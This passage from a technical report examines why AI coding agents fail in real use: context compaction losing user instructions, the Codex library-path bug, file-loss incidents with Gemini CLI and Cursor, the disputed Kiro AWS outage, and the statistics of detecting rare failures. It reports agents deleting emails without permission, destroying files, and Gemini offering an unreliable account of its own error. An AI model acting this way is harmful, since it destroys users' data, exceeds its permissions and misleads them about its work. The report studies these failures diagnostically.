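Other results conflict. MiniMax, an AI developer, reports in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that its model did consistently better when it kept earlier reasoning, especially in software engineering. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) measured a gain of about 2–5% for several Qwen models in conversations with tools. But in *SWE-AGILE* (2026), an agent solved 12.4% of a set of real software issues when it kept its full reasoning and 15.8% when it discarded earlier reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* found that new reasoning on each turn mattered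 more than old reasoning, which helped mainly in longer episodes or when the agent did no new reasoning. The effect probably depends on how developers trained the model and on whether the important conclusions exist anywhere else, so none of these figures shows how much the bug hurt Claude.

### Long sessions and what summaries leave out

Agents tend to do worse as a session goes on, perhaps more because of the number of dependent steps than the length of the text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on chains of up to 32 dependent steps in business decisions. Padding the context with extra text lowered success overall but barely changed how fast success fell with each doubling of the number of steps. Shortening the context made success fall faster. The study therefore attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps and advises against simply cutting off old history.

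*A Scalable Benchmark for Repository-Oriented Long-Horizon Conversational Context Management* (2026) found that most systems that manage an agent's context performed significantly worse as conversations about code repositories grew longer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to models over several turns. Even with only two pieces, the models became slightly less capable and much less reliable, although newer models may cope better.

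A model's style can change early in a session. *ContextEcho* (2026) took snapshots from 57 real Claude Code and Codex sessions and questioned the same model with the context from each. The model's style already differed from its default at the earliest point measured, and the difference persisted through compaction. This does not necessarily mean that the model writes worse code.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when one agent program's compaction threshold was varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. On a task that required reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Removing reasoning before summarizing the context cut GPT-5.4's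 score on the same task from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt Opus 4.6. The study used only a few tasks and two runs of each configuration, so it could easily have missed small effects.

The summaries left out some of the task's rules, and the scores did not measure this loss. In one benchmark, the agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. Once a rule had disappeared, later summaries could not restore it.

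Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The next summary of the conversation dropped 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but about 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the requirements from the code it has already written, but not an instruction such as "don't touch the database files" that existed only in the conversation.

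In Salle and colleagues' experiment, agents began breaking the rules before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that losing an instruction can cause violations. The researchers told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. It deleted emails without permission in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction lowered the number from 30 to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed even an instruction it could see.

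*Governance Decay* (2026) tested the effect of a missing rule more directly. One model violated a rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never did when the rule was added back to the same summary.

Estimates of how many instructions survive compaction vary widely. In Wang and colleagues' study, summarisers kept only 17% of the instructions that the researchers had inserted into long histories, and at most 28.6% of those that occurred naturally in coding tasks. Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in real Claude Code sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models to write the summaries, so the two studies measured different systems.

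### Connected tools and project instructions

*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that prompt size grows roughly in proportion to the number of connected tools. Extra tools hurt some earlier models. When *MCP-Universe* (2025) connected seven servers with 94 tools in total, most of them irrelevant to the task, Claude Sonnet 4's success on navigation tasks fell from 22% to 11%, and GPT-4.1's on browser tasks fell from 23% to 15%. *HumanMCP* (2026) found that small models picked the right tool about 10 percentage points less often from a list of 100 than from a list of 10.

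More recent evidence is mixed. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) gave current agents varying numbers of irrelevant tools, including deliberately misleading ones, and found that the agents almost never confused one server with another and lost no accuracy. The tools needed for each task were always in the list, so the test didn't cover agents that have to find them first. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that agents did better with fewer tools, especially when the context was long.

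The descriptions in a very large collection can also distract an agent. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) gave three open models 1,000 irrelevant skills, which are sets of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The agents loaded no skill in 62% of cases. When the researchers replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills with blanks of similar length, that share fell to 24%. Most of the interference therefore came from the meaning of the descriptions, not the length of the prompt.

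Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, put standing advice about a codebase into every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model. Compared with having no file, files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and files written by the agents lowered it slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. The agents did follow the instructions, which led them to explore and test more and raised costs by over 20% on average.

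Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so a substantial effect is still possible. One file did seem to change how Claude worked. It contained a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With this warning in the prompt, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7.

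### How often the fault lies outside the model

Anthropic's two incidents fit the claim in Jarmak's August 2026 monograph that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. The breadth of the monograph's material makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't count how often this happens. Jarmak graded the sources by the strength of their evidence and assigned the final grades without independent graders. The monograph appeared before searches of three major databases, the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Scopus, were complete.

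One of Jarmak's experiments shows how hard it is to locate a failure. With a better search tool, the agent received at least one file it needed in 56% of tasks, up from 33%. However, the average score for the finished work rose by only 0.035 across 370 tasks. A step after the search was limiting the score, possibly the way the program assembled the prompt, the model's use of the files, or the checks on the result.

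Khatri's examination of near misses suggests that these failures started in the model. The agents had the information they needed but chose a wrong design or made a subtle programming error, and adding the project's instruction file did not turn any of the failures into a success.

Counting failures by origin would require a reliable way to trace each one to its source. In a study that Jarmak cites, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined failures in systems of several cooperating agents and found that the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

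## Failures that start in the user's machine or project

From October 2025 to January 2026, some commands ran more than ten times slower inside OpenAI's Codex than in the same user's terminal. Codex was deleting a setting that some programs use to find their fast numerical libraries, and those programs switched to slow ones without an error message. The model had chosen the right commands, and the servers were working normally. Most users noticed nothing because their machines didn't depend on the setting.

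### How Codex lost the library paths

An environment variable is a named piece of text, such as a list of folders, that a program normally passes to every program it starts. LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on macOS list extra folders where the system should look for shared libraries, which are code that many programs load when they start. Scientific users often rely on these variables. A research cluster, for example, may keep several versions of a library and use the variable to select one.

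Attackers can misuse the same variables to make a program load a malicious library. On September 30, 2025, OpenAI added code to Codex that deleted every variable whose name began with LD_ on Linux or DYLD_ on macOS, a kind of precaution programmers call hardening. Michael Bolin, the OpenAI engineer who later removed the code, explains in *fix: remove existing process hardening from Codex CLI* (2026) that OpenAI added it because it seemed prudent, not in response to any known security problem.

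Codex deleted the variables only from its own environment, but the commands it starts inherit that environment. Suppose a user sets LD_LIBRARY_PATH, then starts Codex, which deletes the variable, and asks it to check a data analysis. When Codex later runs the analysis, Python starts without the variable and looks for the numerical library only in the standard folders. If one of them contains a slower version, Python loads that. The analysis still gives the right answer, but it takes longer, and the agent can't tell why from the output.

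On Linux, the deletion did little to protect Codex itself. According to a comment in the code, the official Linux builds ignore variables such as LD_PRELOAD, which can force a program to load a particular library, and the code cleared them "just to be sure". The commands that Codex started did not ignore the variables, so deleting them caused problems for those commands.

### Why the fault stayed hidden

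Programmers usually test their changes in a debug build, a version of the program that is easier to inspect, while users receive a release build. OpenAI included the hardening only in release builds because it would have interfered with debugging. An engineer trying to reproduce a user's complaint in a debug build would therefore have found the variables in place and the libraries working.

Even in a release build, the deletion was hard to observe. It happened before the program's main function ran, and therefore before Codex started logging. The programmer John Zachary Fitch adds in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that profilers, which measure where a program spends its time, attached too late to record it. Codex gave no warning, and a user who checked the variable in a terminal saw the correct value.

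The fault also occurred only on certain machines. Some programs store the location of their libraries in their own files, so they don't need the variable. Fitch found the problem on machines that had older installations of Conda (a package manager popular in science), used the module systems of research clusters, or kept libraries in unusual folders. On Windows, the hardening function did nothing because it contained only a note to write it later.

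| Condition | The fault slows a command | The fault has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Build of Codex | Release | Debug |
| Operating system | Linux or macOS | Windows |
| Location of the fast library | Known only through the variable | Standard folder, or stored in the program |
| Work | Heavy calculation | Editing text, short tests |

A command became slower only if every condition in the middle column was met. Suppose that 80% of sessions use a release build on Linux or macOS, that 5% of those depend on the variable, and that 20% of that smaller group involve heavy calculation. The fault would then affect 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.8% of all sessions. But a researcher who runs calculations all day on such a machine would hit it in nearly every session.

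On macOS, a user who discovered the missing variable could still have blamed the wrong program, because Apple's own tools also remove DYLD_ variables. *Why does DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH keep disappearing!?* tested three copies of Python. The copy that comes with macOS did not receive the variable, while one installed through the package manager Homebrew did. The third received it only when the user started it directly rather than through its usual launcher program.

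### How large the slowdown was

Fitch reported the cause to OpenAI on January 8, 2026, as issue 8945 in the project's public bug list. His test is easy to repeat. He ran a one-line Python program that prints the two variables, first in a terminal and then through Codex. If a variable has a value in the terminal but is empty through Codex, Codex removed it. OpenAI merged a fix within about a day, roughly 100 days after the first affected release. The company's investigation of complaints about Codex, published on October 31, had not found the fault.

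The cause is well established. In describing the fix, Bolin confirms that commands started by Codex should inherit these variables and that removing them can cause significant performance problems. Bolin cites Fitch's report and an earlier one, issue 8472.

The size of the effect is less certain. Fitch measured a calculation that used Intel's numerical library MKL, which took about 2.71 seconds without the variable and 0.239 seconds with it, a factor of 11.3. He also claims slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that ran on the ordinary processor when it should have run on a graphics processor, but he gives no individual timings. OpenAI's release notes for version 0.80.0 mention slowdowns of more than ten times, but they refer to Fitch's report, so the figure may not be an independent measurement. Fitch also uses his account to advertise his skills to recruiters. He states that the fault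 was the main obstacle to running several cooperating agents in Codex, but nothing in Bolin's text or the release notes supports this.

A slow command can lead a coding agent to a wrong conclusion. If a test suite normally takes three minutes, an 11.3-fold slowdown stretches it to about 34 minutes. An agent program that stops commands after ten minutes would report a timeout. The model might then conclude that its last edit had created an endless loop, or start to optimize code that was already fast enough. Fitch lists timeouts among the symptoms but doesn't describe how the model reacted to them.

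OpenAI removed the hardening from Codex and kept it in a separate program that relays requests to the company's servers. Bolin suggests that a later version could remove the variables from Codex itself but still pass them to the commands it starts. Fitch recommends an automated test that checks whether commands inherit the user's variables, and a way for users to print the environment those commands receive.

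### A crash in the same code

OpenAI had earlier fixed another fault in the hardening code. A user reported that Codex crashed at startup if any environment variable contained a character outside the basic Latin set. In *fix: pre-main hardening logic must tolerate non-UTF-8 env vars*, Bolin reproduces the crash with a variable named RÖDBURK.

UTF-8, the most common way to store text as bytes, represents Ö as two bytes. An older Western European scheme uses a single byte, which is not valid UTF-8 when a D follows it. To find the names beginning with LD_ or DYLD_, Codex read every variable with a function that stops the program if any of them isn't valid UTF-8. RÖDBURK had nothing to do with libraries, but Codex had to read its name to skip it. The corrected code reads the raw bytes.

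Bolin could reproduce the crash in a release build but not in a debug build, which made him suspect the code that runs before the main function. He checked his fix in a release build.

He also added automated tests to check that the code selects only variables beginning with LD_. These tests would have passed throughout the later slowdown because the code worked as designed. They checked which variables Codex deleted, but the damage occurred in the commands that Codex started afterwards. The crash had produced an error message that a user could send to OpenAI, but a user has much less to report when a calculation takes 2.7 seconds instead of 0.2.

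A user's own setup can also break an agent's commands, even when the agent program has no bug. In the forum thread *Codex VSCode extension*, one user reports that every command hung for about a minute and then failed. Codex started each command in a login shell, which ran the machine's start-up scripts again. One of those scripts set up pyenv, a tool for switching between versions of Python, and the second setup conflicted with the first. The user fixed this by making the script skip any setup already done.

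### The folder that Gemini CLI did not create

In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI lost files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, after it overlooked a failed command. Gupta had asked the agent to move a set of coding experiments into a new folder. He described the loss in the post *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*.

A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, reconstructs how the session began. The agent recognized that it could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed a reasonable alternative: creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder, but the command failed, and the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

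If the destination is an existing folder, the move command puts the file inside it. If nothing with that name exists, the command renames the file to that name. A simplified example with three files and a folder called `archive` shows the consequence.

| Command | If the folder exists | If the folder does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir archive` | Creates the folder | Fails, and the agent doesn't notice |
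| `move plan.txt archive` | The folder holds `plan.txt` | `plan.txt` becomes a file called `archive` |
| `move notes.txt archive` | The folder holds two files | `notes.txt` takes the name `archive` and replaces the plan |
| `move data.csv archive` | The folder holds all three files | `data.csv` takes the name `archive` and replaces the notes |

At the end, only one file remains, named `archive` and holding the contents of `data.csv`. This matches the database's summary, *Incident 1178*, in which the moves overwrote all but one of Gupta's files. Each move can succeed without returning an error, so an agent that checks only for error messages gets no signal to stop.

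The shell affects how likely this is. PowerShell's own move command won't replace an existing file unless the user forces it to. The older Windows Command Prompt can replace the file without asking when a script issues the command, and `mv` on Linux replaces files without asking by default. Since the same sequence could have destroyed files on Linux, Gupta's loss is stronger evidence of the danger of an unchecked command than of a problem with Windows.

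A single check would have prevented this failure. Commands return a number when they finish, and zero normally means success. The agent program can pass this number to the model, or the model can list the new folder before it moves the first file. It is even safer to copy the files, compare the copies with the originals, and only then delete the originals.

Gemini's own explanation was unreliable. In the message Gupta published, Gemini wrote that `mkdir` "likely failed silently" and that the files had gone to an unknown location. According to the database's summary, most of them no longer existed. Gemini also wrote that security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder, so it could not have checked whether the files were there. A model explaining its mistake afterwards has only the text of the session to work from, so its explanation is a guess if that text contains no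 sign of the failure.

### Commands for the wrong system

Later reports show clearer mismatches between an agent and an operating system. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding application, reported in *Windows: Terminal commands fail due to macOS sandbox-exec* that every command the agent ran failed after an update. The application was starting each command with `sandbox-exec`, a macOS program that restricts what a command may do and that Windows doesn't have. The failure occurred with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which is good evidence that the fault was in the application. A developer on a Mac could have run the same version without this problem.

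In other cases, the agent issued the right kind of command but got the details wrong. The post *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* describes an attempt by a June 2026 version to delete a single add-on folder. According to the user, faulty quotation marks made the command start at the top of the D: drive, and it deleted a whole installation, games and other files. On Windows, `rmdir /s /q` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the Recycle Bin.

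Quotation marks are a common source of such errors because shells interpret them differently. A path with a space needs quotation marks, or the shell may treat it as two arguments. A backslash separates folders in a Windows path, but in a Linux shell it can cancel the special meaning of the next character. Quoting that is correct in one shell can therefore produce a different path in another. When an agent program passes a command through several programs, each may apply its own quoting rules. The user's post doesn't show which of these errors occurred.

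A mismatch can also damage text without deleting anything. In *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File* (2026), an Antigravity user complains that non-English text repeatedly became unreadable. The agent wrote files with the PowerShell command Set-Content, which on that machine used Windows-1251, an older scheme for Cyrillic letters, while most programming tools expect UTF-8. The two schemes store basic English letters identically, so the damage would have appeared in the first file with a Russian sentence but not in a test project written entirely in English.

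The PowerShell version also affects how text is encoded. Windows PowerShell 5.1 uses the system's older text encoding by default, while PowerShell 7 uses UTF-8. Two colleagues with the same agent and the same version of Windows could therefore get different files from the same command.

Routine updates to agent programs also fix problems specific to one operating system. The Codex release that restored the library paths also fixed a problem with pasting non-ASCII text on Windows, and its changelog lists a change that preserves essential environment variables there.

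These reports can't show whether agents fail more often on Windows than on other operating systems. Users posted them because something had gone wrong, and most diagnosed the problem themselves, with no independent check. Measuring the difference would require running the same agent on the same tasks on each system and recording the shell and its version.

### Permissions as a condition

If a coding agent has permission to carry out its own suggestions, a bad one can cause an outage. In mid-December 2025, a system that customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused the interruption, but Amazon denies this.

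The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to its account, as summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Kiro to make changes, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

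Amazon replied publicly that the interruption was due to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any other tool or a manual action could have caused it. It calls the interruption brief and extremely limited. The interruption affected only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting.

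The accounts agree that the permissions were too broad but differ on whether the agent's decision also counts as a cause. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did delete it, both explanations can be true, because the agent chose a destructive action and the permissions allowed it.

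Permissions can change how often an agent causes harm even when its judgement stays the same. If an agent proposes a harmful change in one of every 1,000 tasks and a human reviewer stops nine out of ten such changes, the agent causes harm once in 10,000 tasks. If it is allowed to act without review, it causes harm once in 1,000. An evaluation that gives the agent a disposable copy of the system might not count a deletion as harm, especially if the agent then rebuilds everything correctly.

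Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. Showing that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, however, also requires knowing how often engineers make the same choice without an agent. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement doesn't include mistake rates with or without them.

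After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. The Decoder argues that this change casts doubt on user error as the only explanation. The argument is fairly weak, because peer review also catches human mistakes. But the new requirement does support the view that the missing approval step mattered, whether a person or the agent chose the command.

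The evidence for other Amazon outages is weaker. The Financial Times described a second AWS incident, involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A similar dispute arose in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's online store. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss them. Amazon maintains that only one of these incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact.

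Many developers who use agents don't consistently review the results. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project. The survey covers code, not commands on live systems, and SonarSource benefits from concern about unchecked code because it sells a tool for checking code.

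Permissions can also be too narrow. According to a forum post, *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, the compiler for the Mojo programming language crashed because Codex's default macOS sandbox blocked a harmless request to the operating system for the processor's cache sizes. The same program compiled normally in a terminal. Inside Codex, the agent could not compile its code or run tests that required compiled code, so it lacked the feedback that usually exposes its mistakes.

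### Code that runs only where the agent wrote it

An agent's finished code can also depend on the user's machine, for instance if it needs a library that is installed there but missing from the project's list of dependencies. An agent may install such a library during a long task to get past an error and then fail to list it.

Even a few undeclared libraries can prevent a project from running on many other machines. If a project needs three, and each is present on 80% of other machines independently, only 0.8³, or about 51%, of those machines can run it. In practice, people who do similar work often have the same libraries, so the project may run for the agent's user and all their close colleagues but fail for nearly everyone else.

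*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, the clean-environment experiment described at the beginning, tested 300 projects that three agents wrote from 100 prompts. Overall, 68.3% of the projects ran, but the rate was 89.2% for Python and 44.0% for Java. Each prompt asked for only one language, so the gap may exist because the Java tasks were harder rather than because the agents were worse at Java.

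The experiment also found that projects loaded, on average, 13.5 times as many libraries when they ran as the agents had declared. Most of this difference need not be a mistake, because a package manager automatically installs the libraries that a declared library needs. But a long chain of indirect dependencies gives a project more ways to break later. If the agent doesn't specify exact versions, a new release of an indirect dependency can stop a working program.

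File paths cause similar failures. An agent sees the full location of the project in its prompt and in the output of its commands, and it can copy that location into the code. A program that opens `/Users/anna/project/data.csv` works for Anna and fails on a server, where the folder doesn't exist. Capital letters in file names can also cause failures. Windows and macOS usually treat `Data.csv` and `data.csv` as the same file, while Linux treats them as different files. A program that an agent writes on a Mac can therefore use the wrong capitalization, pass every test there and fail on a Linux server.

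Other code depends on how fast the machine is. Suppose an agent writes a test that starts a web server, waits two seconds and then sends a request. On the developer's laptop the server is ready after one second. On a busy shared machine it needs three, so the test fails even though the server works. Silva and colleagues limited the processors and memory available to ordinary tests and found that the failure rates of many changed as a result. The usual fix is to check repeatedly whether the server is ready, up to a generous time limit, instead of waiting for a fixed time.

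An agent that encounters such a failure may make the code worse. If it increases the delay from two seconds to five, the test passes on that machine but still fails on a slower one, and every run takes three seconds longer.

Running the finished project in a new container, with only the declared libraries and a different folder name, would expose many missing dependencies and hard-coded paths. It might not expose an assumption about speed, because the container may run on the same fast computer. A Linux container on a Mac can reveal wrong capitalization in a file name if it has its own copy of the files. If it shares the Mac's folder, it may also ignore capitalization as the Mac does, so the wrong name would still work.

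## Why tests and benchmarks miss these failures

Developers' tests missed the routing error, the idle-session bug and the library-path bug, and all three reached users. This is partly because a rare failure may not occur in a few hundred test runs, and a small drop in quality is hard to tell from the ordinary variation in scores. Developers also test under different conditions from the ones their users work in.

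### How many runs a rare failure takes

If a failure occurs in a share r of independent runs, a tester who makes n runs sees it at least once with probability

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − r)^n.

Anthropic's routing error misdirected 0.8% of requests at first. At that rate, 100 test runs have only a 55% chance of including an affected request. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 373 runs, the solution to (1 − 0.008)^n = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.992.

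That figure assumes that every affected run visibly fails. If the agent recovers in nine out of ten affected runs, only 0.08% of all runs visibly fail, and the tester needs about 3,740 runs. The tester also has to recognize the failure. An agent that normally fails a fifth of its tasks will fail about 75 times in 373 runs, and three more failures won't stand out unless they leave an unusual trace, such as a Thai character in English text.

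The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a tester makes n runs and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)^n, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 1%.

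This bound holds only for the conditions sampled. Suppose a fault makes every run fail on 5% of machines, like agent B's failure in the first section. A company makes 100 runs on each of ten machines, and all 1,000 succeed. The 3/n rule then seems to put the failure rate below 0.3%. But the chance that none of the ten machines has the fault is 60% (0.95^10), and in that case more runs on those machines would not reveal it. The company would need to test 59 machines to have a 95% chance of including an affected one, but one run on each would be enough.

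### Why a small fall in the score looks like chance

Most complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026 concerned somewhat worse work rather than outright failure. To detect such a decline, a developer has to compare two success rates, each of which varies by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n) for pass/fail tasks, where s is the score and n is the number of tasks. An agent that solves 80% of 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

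Statistical power is the probability that a comparison detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose an update lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%, and the developer wants 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The usual approximation for the number of independent runs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,940.

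The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 500 runs of each version, the developer would detect the fall about one time in five. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many runs.

#### Comparing versions on the same tasks

The developer can save runs by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Suppose the results come out like this:

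| | New version solves the task | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version solves the task | 73% | 7% |
| Old version fails | 4% | 16% |

The scores are still 80% and 77%, but the versions disagree on only 11% of the tasks: 7% are solved only by the old version and 4% only by the new one. The variance of the difference per task is 0.07 + 0.04 − 0.03² = 0.109, compared with 0.337 for separate tasks, so the number needed falls to about 950 tasks for each version. McNemar's test, which Jarmak lists for paired pass/fail results, uses only the disagreements, so here it would compare about 67 tasks that only the old version solved with 38 that only the new one solved.

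Pairing helps only to the extent that the two versions tend to fail on the same tasks. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on 34% of tasks, and the developer would again need about 2,940 tasks. The agent's randomness also makes results differ, because two identical versions that each solve a task half the time will get different results on it half the time.

Running each task several times averages out some of this randomness. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, four attempts per task halve the variance of a model's score. Even unlimited attempts would remove only two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness. In a similar example with true/false questions, temperature 0 removes the randomness within each question but triples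 the variance between questions, so the total stays the same and repeated attempts can no longer reduce it.

#### Fewer independent tasks than the number suggests

A benchmark may also contain less information than its number of tasks suggests. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one, as if the test had only a ninth as many questions. Coding benchmarks have the same problem when they take many tasks from one repository, because such tasks tend to succeed or fail together, as Nguyen (2026) observes in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*.

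Nguyen's experiments used a small coding agent built on Google's open model Gemma 4. The unchanged agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, solved 10 every time, and solved the other 35 in only some runs. Those 35 tasks produced all the variation between repeats, which moved the total by 1.17 points when the agent ran again. The 83 unsolved tasks could not have revealed a decline, because a fault can't lower a score that is already zero.

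The noise can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Nguyen selected three modifications that had beaten the original agent by 1.0 to 6.2 points in a first test. On new tasks, two did slightly worse than the original, and the third gained 4.1 points but narrowly missed the threshold Nguyen had set in advance. AI agents ran these experiments and wrote the analysis, and a human approved only the use of machines and the releases. An independent replication would therefore be valuable.

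Published comparisons often understate the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

A developer who reacts to every statistically significant drop will get many false alarms. With 20 independent benchmarks and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one will show a significant change when nothing has changed. With a stricter threshold, the developer will get fewer false alarms but miss more real declines.

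#### What it helps to know the condition

Comparing the two versions takes far fewer runs if the developer knows which kind of run is affected. Suppose the fall from 80% to 77% comes entirely from the tenth of runs that resume an old session, where success drops from 80% to 50%. Detecting the change takes about 2,940 runs of each version if the developer compares overall scores, but only about 36 of each if they test resumed sessions alone.

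### Too many combinations to try

A developer who deliberately tests different conditions soon has too many combinations to cover. For example, an agent may run on Windows or Linux, in a new or resumed session, and with or without extra tools. Ten settings with two options each have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and at 36 runs per combination, a full test would take almost 37,000 runs.

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and elsewhere have developed a way to choose a small part of these combinations. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, start from the observation that many faults depend on only a few settings at once. A set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings will trigger any fault that depends on just two. Three settings have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

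| Test | System | Session | Fast library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linux | New | In a standard folder |
| 2 | Linux | Resumed | In a special folder |
| 3 | Windows | New | In a special folder |
| 4 | Windows | Resumed | In a standard folder |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of their values. Such a table is called a covering array. The number of tests it avoids grows quickly with the number of settings. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a factory control system with 20 controls of ten positions each has 10^20 combinations, but 180 tests cover every pair.

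For ten on/off settings, six tests are enough. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, print this array, in which 1 means on and 0 means off:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
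| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Test 1 turns every setting on, so it covers the case where both settings in a pair are on. Each setting is also on in exactly two of the other five tests. There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, and each setting gets a different pair of tests. So for any two settings, at least one test has the first on and the second off, and at least one has the reverse. Between them, two settings are on in at most four of those five tests, so at least one test has both off.

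#### Faults that need three or four settings

Tests that cover every pair of settings can still miss combinations of three. In columns A, B and C of the array, the six tests contain only the patterns 111, 000, 001, 010 and 100. They therefore miss any fault that appears only when A and B are on and C is off, even though they include each pair of those settings. In total, the array contains 660 of the 960 possible combinations of three settings.

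The array does worse with combinations of four settings, because any four on/off settings have 16 combinations and six tests can include at most six of them. The library-path bug needed four conditions at once, so the array would probably have missed it unless the tester happened to arrange the columns so that one test included all four.

A tester can demand more. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, list the smallest possible number of tests for ten on/off settings:

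| Combinations covered | Smallest number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every pair of settings | 6 |
| Every three settings | 12 |
| Every four settings | 24 |
| All ten settings | 1,024 |

Researchers have measured how many settings it takes to trigger a fault. In one web server that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, about 40% of failures needed a single value, such as a file name above a certain length. Another 30% needed two values together, and almost 90% needed three or fewer. Other studies found that pairwise tests could catch from 50 to 97% of faults. NIST reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls and found an error that needed four values at once, including exactly 31 elapsed days and a charged battery. As of 2009, Kuhn and colleagues knew of no fault that needed more than six.

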